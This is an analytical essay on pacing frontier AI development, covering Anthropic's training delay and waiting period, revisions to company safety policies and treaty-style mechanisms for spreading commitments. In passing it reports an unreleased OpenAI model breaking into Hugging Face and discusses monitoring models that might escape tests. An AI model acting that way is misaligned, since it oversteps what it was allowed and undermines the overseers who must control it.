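A six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining run postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by an estimated two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the delay, mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can still improve existing models, run experiments and find better training methods, and a run that starts in January can probably use whatever they have learned by then. The estimate covers only the pretraining delay, so moving 100 people to other work may slow Anthropic more.

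Amodei and Lifland measure different things. Six weeks could be a large part of one company's lead over another and still make little difference to when the world gets dangerous AI. But if the delay barely slows Anthropic's progress, Anthropic also loses little of its lead. In Gan's model, arriving six weeks late would lower a developer's chance of the prize from 33% to 31%. Arriving 2 or 3 days late would lower it by less than 0.2 percentage points.

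Investors didn't seem to expect a heavy cost. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. This is only a rough indication, because the essay containing the announcement included much else that might have moved the price.

The delay could have even less effect than Lifland estimates. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the announcement would describe part of a normal cycle. Another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public.

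### A waiting period of 14 days

Anthropic is also trying out a shorter version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on more capable ones.

The wait could matter more than the pretraining delay because it applies again with each new model. Lifland calculates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. The 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would give median delays of about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These estimates are highly uncertain, and those for the longer wait assume the rule covers every small improvement to a model.

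Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the same AI Futures Project forecasting model as Lifland. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their results broadly agree with Lifland's but aren't independent evidence, because they rely on the same forecasting model. Both sets of results fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei, in his September essay, hoped pacing could provide.

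Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer almost absurdly small. Häggström had earlier compared pacing to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After the second essay, Häggström revised the slower speed from 50 km/h to 85.

### How rivals responded

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in the first days after the announcement, OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails and supported limits for the whole industry. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models that predict text better than a set level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

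Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a limit on pretraining perplexity would help, but less than other forms of pacing (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). A developer could game the measure by building a very capable model that scores badly on it. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't measure progress made after pretraining.

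A promise that binds every developer at once would avoid the lost lead in Gan's model. But support for such a promise doesn't show that OpenAI slowed down because Anthropic did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence leads others to race, whatever example it sets on safety. If that is right, a six-week pause in pretraining removes only a little of the pressure Anthropic puts on its competitors.

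## Why commitments are weakened, and how they spread

Partial adoption can lead to full adoption or peak before companies retreat, depending on how they respond to one another, so a count of signatures on a single date doesn't show which will happen. The number of companies with a published safety policy rose from one in September 2023 to twelve by December 2025, but two months later the first company to publish one withdrew its best-known promise.

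### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Much like the Seoul commitments that followed, it consisted mainly of if-then rules. Once a model reached a danger threshold, Anthropic needed stricter safeguards before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell too far behind. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote allowed it to relax them if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent protection.

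Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, split these duties into two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second contains stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

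Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in a post published the same day. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. A single company might also be unable to build some safeguards for future models, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The stricter safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 had proved affordable, so cost had not been the obstacle so far. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

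A company that pauses alone removes its own contribution to the risk, so the world does not become less safe merely because rivals continue. Total risk rises only if the remaining developers speed up, serve the paused company's customers with much weaker safeguards, or miss safety research that the company would have done, and if these effects outweigh the risk that the pause removes. In Gan's model of the race, one developer's near-halt lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. But the model assumes that all developers are equally careful, so it leaves out the danger that Anthropic describes. Anthropic says this danger is likely enough to prepare for but does not quantify it.

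In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research institute, credits the company with honesty about its constraints but worries that other developers will use the new version of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more broadly to letting companies set the pace while they compete for customers and investors, and notes that Anthropic was winning that competition.

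Anthropic can still choose to pause. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments don't cover, and in November the company delayed a training run. An unpromised pause reduces risk as much as a promised one while it lasts, but rivals can't count on it when making their own plans.

Some revisions attracted less attention. Anthropic (2026) reports in its version history that it finished one round of tests three days late and then extended the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring its security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Other changes strengthened the policy. Since April 2026, for example, the trust that oversees Anthropic's public mission has been able to request outside reviews of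 the company's risk reports.

### Adjusting to a careless rival

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in areas such as hacking and biology, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability. Since April 2025, the policy has explicitly allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with either level of capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

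This reasoning applies better to misuse than to accidents. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and the filters on a rival's equally capable model stop 40%. Attackers can already use the rival's model, so weakening OpenAI's filters might add little risk. But if OpenAI relaxed its monitoring of a model that might escape from a test, it would add a new danger to the one the rival already poses, and OpenAI's own condition should rule that out.

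The requirement to stay above the rival is a weak limit by itself. OpenAI could go from 95% to 45% and still meet it. If every developer had the same clause, each cut by the least careful one would lower the minimum for the others. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. It also reported that OpenAI had stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, found the new structure more sensible but said the text "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

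The framework was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a model as Critical for the first time. OpenAI had expected to update the text before any model reached that level, but it announced a rewrite in August only after finding that Astra might already have reached it and after another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing power. OpenAI was therefore tightening its safeguards even though its policy allowed it to loosen them.

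Google DeepMind takes a similar position in its February 2025 framework. It recommends some measures to the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers took them, and warns that its own adoption may depend on what others do. Protecting model weights is a good example, since a thief who wants a powerful model can steal the least protected one.

Google has also withdrawn a promise that had no such condition. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Google pledged in 2018, after employees protested, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the pledge in early 2025, citing competition among its reasons. Wildeford sees a pattern of companies making bold promises while the public is watching and quietly retreating when their interests change.

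### Promises that depend on other companies

A conditional promise ("we will if others do") protects a company from the disadvantage of holding back alone. It can also give others a reason to take part, as in the participation game, where each member of a small coalition stays because the rest would cut emissions less if it left.

Anthropic's current policy contains three promises of this kind. Two concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

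- **If Anthropic has a clear lead**, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- **If all competitors at that level have strong safety measures**, it will delay as needed until its own are at least as good.
- **If a competitor has a better safeguard** that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

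None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with several rivals and one of them is careless. The second promise applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful, so one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. For that promise to apply, Anthropic also needs strong evidence about its rivals' safeguards. If two equally careful companies each wait for such evidence from the other, neither company's promise takes effect.

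Agreements can limit this danger by making commitments conditional on others' participation only until the agreement takes effect. Kyoto's ratification threshold protected countries that ratified early from being bound alone, but once the treaty was in force, Canada's withdrawal did not release any other country from its obligations.

### A chain of three companies

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are considering the same costly safeguard. Alder will adopt it whatever the others do. Birch will adopt it if at least one other company does, and Cedar only if both others do. Alder's unconditional commitment leads to full adoption, because Birch follows Alder and Cedar then follows them both.

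Now suppose Alder's policy also requires at least one other company to take part. The table shows how many companies end up with the safeguard under each policy. In the last three rows, all three companies have adopted it before one quits for good.

| Situation | Alder's promise is unconditional | Alder needs one other company |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has adopted yet | 3 | 0 |
| All three have adopted | 3 | 3 |
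| Cedar quits | 2 | 2 |
| Birch quits | 1 | 0 |
| Alder quits | 0 | 0 |

Alder's switch from an unconditional promise to a conditional one makes no difference while everyone is taking part, but it means that nobody will start. It also makes Birch's departure more damaging. When Birch quits, Cedar no longer has two partners and leaves too. Alder would have stayed under its unconditional promise, but now it leaves as well, so Birch's departure ends everyone's commitment.

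Cedar is the hardest to persuade, but its departure does the least damage because neither of the others was relying on it. Alder's departure does the most damage. Anthropic's 2026 revision resembles Alder's change of policy, and the revision's effect depends on whether any other developer was relying on Anthropic's promise.

If Cedar wrongly believes that Birch has quit, Cedar leaves even though everyone has kept their word, so conditional promises work best when companies can see whether the condition holds. Pachocki's proposal to base limits partly on perplexity would help them check, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has decided to publish changes in its own perplexity scores. OpenAI has not settled where the shared limits would lie or what a company would have to show to pass one. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s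 ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted a "reality check" on how hard it would be to get all frontier developers to agree.

Developers could also sign an agreement to pause together if a model crosses a danger threshold. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists this among several forms of cooperation and warns that fear of American competition law may deter companies even where the fear is unfounded.

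### How safety policies multiplied

METR came up with the idea of a frontier safety policy, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Wildeford reports from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had new frameworks by the Seoul deadline in February 2025.

Later adopters copied the general form more completely than the demanding parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks twelve policies for nine elements, such as danger thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for stopping development. Adding up its results for each company gives these totals:

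| Company | Elements out of nine |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 |
| Amazon | 8 |
| Magic | 7 |
| xAI | 6 |
| Naver, Nvidia | 5 |
| Cohere | 4 |

The three earliest policies contain all nine elements, while the nine later ones contain 6.9 on average. All twelve companies promise some safeguards on released models, some form of accountability and future updates. Only eight say when they would stop developing a model, and seven say they will test for a model's full abilities, which matters because a less thorough test can miss a dangerous ability. The count predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which made the company's conditions for stopping much narrower.

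Even policies with all nine elements can differ in substance. OpenAI bases its threshold for biological weapons on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind similarly compares its models with a world without generative AI. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under a literal reading, a new Meta model might not reach the threshold if a rival had already released one that gave the same help. A rival's release could therefore weaken Meta's requirements without any change to the text, whereas OpenAI has to announce an adjustment.

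### Whether safety methods reach non-adopters

A non-adopter could use an adopter's safety methods without signing anything. Some evidence suggests that methods spread between developers. Anthropic says some companies have introduced filters similar to its own against biological weapons, though it doesn't name the companies. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise. The Frontier Model Forum also arranged for its members to share information about risks, but Felstead notes that few details are public.

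These channels mostly connect adopters with one another. The Forum members that Felstead lists are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which signed at Seoul. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign at Seoul. They have signed Chinese commitments with similar wording, but that doesn't show they use the same methods. Z.ai took a more practical step when it delayed GLM-5.3 to strengthen its safeguards, but Z.ai is a Seoul signatory.

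Clean technology can spread to countries without carbon limits because it saves money there too. Developers that have made no safety commitments have a similar commercial reason to copy safeguards their customers want. But monitoring that uses 20% more computing power makes a model more expensive to train or run, and much of the benefit goes to people who aren't the developer's customers. Further research might reduce the cost, but a developer with no commitment would choose such monitoring only if it became very cheap or protected the company.

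Open-weight models are another obstacle to the spread of safeguards. A developer that hasn't adopted the commitments could copy Anthropic's filters perfectly, but once it released its model's weights, it could apply the filters only to copies on servers it controlled. Cleaner furnaces don't have this problem, because they stay clean after the manufacturer sells them.

Courts might spread safety practices where the market doesn't. Wildeford points out that courts often judge negligence partly by what similar companies normally do. If most developers used a particular safeguard, a company that had never promised to use it could be held to a higher standard after an accident.

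### Did early adopters cause later adoption?

In a 2026 post, Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. The dates are consistent with this, but all three companies were hearing the same warnings and METR's proposal, and after Seoul they also shared a deadline. The later policies might have appeared even if Anthropic had never published its own.

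The first adopter's credit depends heavily on how much its example influenced others. Suppose one of five equally risky developers adopts a safeguard, two more follow, and the risks add up. If the two would have acted anyway, the first adopter is responsible for one fifth of the full benefit, a proportionality ratio of 1. If they acted only because of its example, it is responsible for three fifths, a ratio of 3. If its example led them to copy only half the substance, it is responsible for two fifths (0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4), a ratio of 2.

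Companies that endorse a position in quick succession aren't necessarily imitating one another. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Amodei's essay may have influenced the timing of these endorsements more than the companies' views, and endorsing slower development requires little of a company. A day earlier, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, had reported that at a staff meeting, Sam Altman was already discussing a joint pause with rivals. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

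OpenAI's decision to let in embedded assessors is a more plausible case of imitation, because the measure is unusual and somewhat burdensome. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce two months later. The plan includes secure on-site work, rules on conflicts of interest and procedures for publishing results. However, OpenAI also had its own reason to invite outsiders in after the Hugging Face breach.

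Stronger evidence would come from comparing companies that face the same public pressure but differ in how closely they compete with an early adopter. If imitation matters, the close competitors should adopt sooner. Internal records showing that a board approved a safeguard because a rival had it would be more direct evidence, as would a later policy that repeated an unusual threshold or an error from an earlier one.

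Retreats also test whether companies follow one another's example. If Anthropic's example persuaded others to adopt policies, its decision to weaken its own should lead some of them to do the same, as GovAI fears. OpenAI's new monitoring is evidence against this, but it followed a serious security failure that could have outweighed any influence from Anthropic. OpenAI's rewritten framework will be better evidence, especially if it changes when OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in response to a careless rival.

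## Measures that make staying outside costly

Setting a good example influences only the companies that want to follow it. Several environmental agreements also made it expensive to stay outside. Such a measure has to suit the way a coalition fails. Some coalitions have too few members, and others lose customers to outsiders. In AI, outsiders may also use the members' restraint to pull ahead.

### Agreements that wait for enough members

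Kyoto's ratification clause, which required 55 countries and 55% of the industrialised group's 1990 emissions, protected countries that ratified early from being bound alone.

The clause also made refusing less attractive. The United States had produced about 36% of the group's emissions and Russia about 17%. After the United States rejected the treaty, the remaining countries could reach 64% with Russia but only 47% without it. Russia couldn't free-ride on Kyoto's cuts, because the treaty couldn't take effect unless Russia joined. It ratified in late 2004, some months after the EU had agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization. A threshold gives the last country needed a reason to join and the power to ask for something in return.

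In the ten-country participation game, suppose the agreement starts only if all ten join. Each country then gets 40.5 by signing and nothing by refusing, so all ten sign. This works only if countries believe the agreement will be abandoned when one refuses. But if one country refuses, the other nine can still get 32 each by going ahead, and the one that refused gets 72. A country that expects the others to go ahead will stay out. The threat to abandon the agreement is believable only where a smaller group would gain nothing by carrying on.

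None of the four main sets of AI commitments has a clause that delays its obligations until certain developers have signed. An agreement to slow down could include one. In Gan's model of a three-company race, each developer's expected value is 0.48 if all three race and 1.6 if all three nearly halt their research, so each does better by signing an agreement that takes effect only if all three sign. One developer wouldn't slow down alone, because its expected value would fall to 0.38. But if two would gain by slowing together, the third could refuse to sign and expect them to slow down anyway.

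Like Kyoto, an AI agreement should have a double test for taking effect, requiring both a minimum number of developers and a minimum share of the computing power used to train frontier models. With only the first requirement, a dozen small developers could bring the agreement into force without the leading ones. A threshold doesn't stop members from leaving later, as Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto showed.

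### The Montreal Protocol and access to chips

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members agreed to stop trading these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A country that stayed out would lose export markets and foreign supplies for its factories.

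Members had their own reasons to carry out this threat. The import ban protected their manufacturers from rivals that still used CFCs and stopped production from moving abroad. But a few countries acting alone would mostly have cut themselves off from the rest of the market. The treaty therefore also set a threshold of at least eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption.

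Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the Montreal Protocol, and production of CFCs has almost ended. How much the trade restrictions contributed is hard to tell, because a threat that works is rarely carried out. It also helped that a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, that substitutes were feasible, and that rich countries paid for much of the switch in poorer ones. But Barrett's review of existing treaties supports the case for penalties. Nordhaus summarises it as finding that very few treaties for global public goods get countries to do much more than they would have done anyway, and that those that succeed include penalties from outside the agreement, such as lost trade.

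Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent of a CFC supply. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) cite the argument that computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" because it depends on hardware from a concentrated supply chain. A developer with fewer chips trains more slowly, so chip controls directly affect the race.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. These controls may slow Chinese developers down, but they don't encourage them to adopt a safety framework, because the controls depend on where a company is and adopting a framework wouldn't restore its access to chips. Montreal's restrictions gave countries a reason to join, because a country could escape them by becoming a member.

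Governments could offer access to chips as a reward, which might persuade countries to sign an AI treaty. Scholefield and colleagues propose one that would require audits of models, security and company governance when training computation exceeds a set amount. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. To make this offer, Washington would have to give up part of what it regards as a strategic advantage, and the offer would lose value as China learned to make better chips itself.

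### Nordhaus's climate club

In a climate club, members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to get countries to join.

Nordhaus gives an example with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, in which the other high-income countries have joined and the United States is deciding. Without a tariff, joining costs it $11.9 billion a year in emissions cuts and saves it $10.7 billion in climate damage. Staying out costs only $0.3 billion and still saves $7.3 billion, mostly thanks to other countries. A 4% tariff reverses the result:

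| Tariff on outsiders | US net benefit if it joins | US net benefit if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States gains from trade as a member by taxing imports from countries still outside. That gain disappears once everyone has joined, but the penalty for leaving remains. With a 2% tariff, the United States would lose $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside.

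The threat of tariffs is credible in this model because small tariffs benefit the countries that impose them by lowering the prices foreign sellers receive, whereas many other sanctions hurt both sides.

Nordhaus tested tariffs from 0 to 10% on a world of 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff. With one, the result depended on how much the club asked of its members:

| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if all join | Tariff that secures all or nearly all the possible gains |
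|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% |
| $25 | 18% | 3% |
| $50 | 36% | 5% |
| $100 | 72% | none up to 10% secures full participation |

A climate club can achieve less by requiring a higher carbon price. At medium tariffs, a club that requires a $100 price achieves a lower average carbon price worldwide than one that requires $50, because most countries prefer paying the tariff to joining. With so few members, outsiders face the tariff in only a few markets.

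These are a model's predictions, and no club of this kind exists. The model assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to permit the tariffs and prohibit retaliation, but that change would also need wide agreement.

An AI club could copy the idea by closing part of its members' markets to developers that haven't made certain commitments. The tariff would be harder to copy because many of the models that worry governments are free to download, and a 4% tariff on a free product would be zero.

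### The European carbon border charge

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) has been fully in force since January 2026. Its purpose is to replace the free permits that protected European industry from competitors with lower carbon costs (Neder 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*). The mechanism covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen.

If making a tonne of foreign steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and European permits cost €80 each, the full charge is €160. If the steelmaker has already paid a carbon price at home of €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer deducts €40 and owes €120. The actual charge starts much lower because the EU reduces it while European plants still get free permits.

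A European border charge removes an outsider's cost advantage in Europe but has no effect on its sales elsewhere, so it addresses leakage better than low membership. Nordhaus gives the example of American coal-fired power stations, a major source of emissions that a border charge would barely affect, since the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity.

The deduction does give governments some reason to act, since they can collect money that their exporters would otherwise pay to the EU. Bourany (2024) notes that trade partners may also adopt climate policies to lower the carbon footprint of their exports. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that the EU's rules explicitly recognise Turkey's emissions trading system. Either incentive could explain Turkey's scheme, but its existence doesn't show that either one caused it.

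The charge is credible because it is already law, raises money, and protects European manufacturers who would object if it were repealed. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports a provisional deal on 1 December to add 417 products from 2028. These products are made largely of steel or aluminium, and foreign companies could otherwise avoid the charge by exporting them instead of the raw metal. The deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", which gives outsiders a reason to lobby.

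It is too early to measure CBAM's effect because importers can't buy certificates for their 2026 imports until 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Until then, the best evidence comes from modelling studies, in which Chen and colleagues found lower leakage with such measures.

An AI border charge would make foreign developers pay for the safeguards they skip, but it would probably win back few customers. Suppose safeguards accounted for $0.31 of the $1.86 that closed models cost per million tokens in mid-2025. A charge of $0.31 would raise the price of open models from $0.23 to $0.54, still less than a third of the closed price.

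### Market access and government purchasing

Governments can also bar developers that refuse a safeguard from their markets. Suppose the safeguard costs a developer 5% of its revenue, and the developer makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. Adopting the safeguard is more profitable if refusing would lose the developer more than 12.5% of its sales. Losing a government customer that buys 3% of its output would cost it only 1.2% of revenue, but losing a region that buys 20% would cost it 8%.

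The EU market is large enough for its rules to influence developers elsewhere. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company trained it, and sets the strictest duties for the most powerful models. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or order it to withdraw a model. The threat of these penalties probably helped persuade developers to sign the EU's voluntary code. But a developer can also keep its models out of the EU, as Meta did with a new set of models in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation.

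California and New York have written some of the voluntary commitments into law for large developers. New York requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours. CSIS finds that modest bills resembling existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The state laws therefore mainly bring careless developers up to the usual standard rather than raise it. They may not last, since a federal task force has orders to challenge state AI laws in court.

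Purchasing rules need less legal authority, because a government can choose its suppliers. American agencies already require security approval for the cloud services they use, and they could similarly require audits of AI models. A company with few public contracts would lose little under such rules. A government can also use its purchasing power against safety commitments, as the Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic.

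### Insurance

A company can't lose more than it owns, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit. A developer with $50 billion in assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves that chance would prevent an average of $5 billion of harm a year, but it would save the company only $0.25 billion, so the company wouldn't buy it.

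Now suppose the law requires $300 billion of insurance. If the insurer prices the risk accurately, the safeguard lowers the premium by $1.5 billion, so the company buys the safeguard. A developer without safeguards pays a higher premium, or finds no insurer and can't operate. The threat of higher premiums or refusal is credible because an insurer that carelessly covers risky developers loses its own money.

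Insurance can also make companies less careful, since the insurer pays for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but also insurers that underpriced their policies to win business or encouraged clients to hide information. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer, where market pressure is weakest.

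For frontier AI, Trout thinks this would require a narrow mandate covering catastrophic risks, ideally with one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. The mandate would also bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though that company didn't fund the study.

### The American pre-release framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave three agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities, set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for those models. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.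 An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*.

The order expressly rules out any licensing requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Critics argue that it works as licensing anyway, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models came ten days after the order. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted, which Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes to pressure from the administration. A developer that has watched both events can hardly regard the review as optional.

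The White House denies that the government approves private companies' releases, according to an official quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report.

The framework penalizes companies that stay outside it, as Nordhaus recommends for climate coalitions, but the penalty is hard to predict. Anthropic had already agreed, according to CSIS, to let a government centre test its models before release, but the June order still applied to it. Companies have less reason to cooperate if they can be penalized anyway. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary form of licensing imposed after release.

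The penalty may also be legally weak. An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that Congress had not authorized. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds export-control law a poor fit, partly because the administration had withdrawn the rule that would have covered model weights.

### Matching the measure to the failure

| Measure | Too few members | Lost customers | Racing |
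|---|---|---|---|
| Participation threshold | Yes, until the agreement starts | Only if close rivals join | Yes, if it needs every leader |
| Market-access law | Yes, for companies that sell there | Yes, in that market | Weakly |
| Purchasing rules | Weakly | Yes, for public contracts | No |
| Border charge | Weakly | Yes, where safety costs drive prices | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, for companies under that law | Yes, if rivals must insure too | Yes, if speed raises premiums |
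| Chip limits | Only if joining restores access | A little, by limiting rivals' capacity | Yes |
| American pre-release review | Yes, for covered models | Partly | Weakly |

Racing is the hardest failure to correct by restricting sales. A developer that expects to gain enormously from being first may accept losing a market for a few years. It can also keep using an unreleased model for its own research while a government reviews the model. Rules on training, chips or the use of AI in AI research apply earlier, when they can still affect the pace of development.

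### Small companies, competition law and retaliation

Compliance costs favour large companies. A $5 million audit is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion, and 5% for one with $100 million. High thresholds partly solve this, and American state bills often apply only above a certain amount of training computation, spending or revenue. Secret rules are harder to defend. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed its framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked it to publish the text. Large developers would lose only their head start if it did.

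Competition law is a bigger obstacle for agreements between companies. If the leading developers agree to delay their models, they restrict output, as a cartel does. Felstead also lists price fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging sensitive information as possible concerns. Congress could create an exemption modelled on existing laws for joint research, or regulators could say which kinds of safety cooperation they allow, as Anthropic asked in 2024. A rule that a government imposes on each company separately largely avoids the problem.

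Retaliation could undo the measures that depend on trade. Most of the companies heavily affected by the EU's AI Act are American, and in 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules harmed American technology companies. Applying the same rule to domestic and foreign developers weakens the excuse for retaliation, and a larger group of countries is harder to punish. Stratfor warns that American limits on American models could also help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad. Conditions on market access avoid this in the United States, because they apply to every seller, but they do not help an American company competing with a Chinese one in a third country such as Brazil.

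### Checking a model at the border

The carbon border charge depends on measurements that have no equivalent in AI. Accredited verifiers check emissions reports from foreign plants (The Brussels Times, *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance*, 2026). If an importer doesn't use a plant's verified emissions, the charge is based on default values (*CBAM Documentation for African Exporters*, 2026).

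No inspector can measure a model's risk in the same way. Small changes to a test's wording can alter the result, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might do harm. Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 statement by Britain's AISI that tests can't yet establish with confidence that a system is safe.

A government can still check what the developer did. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules for developing and releasing frontier models can be open to verification and independent audit. Regulators could also adapt the default values to AI by treating a powerful model as dangerous until its developer provides evidence that it isn't. Training computation can help identify which models need checking, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that it is "a screen, not a definition of risk",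 since cheap further training can change what a model can do.

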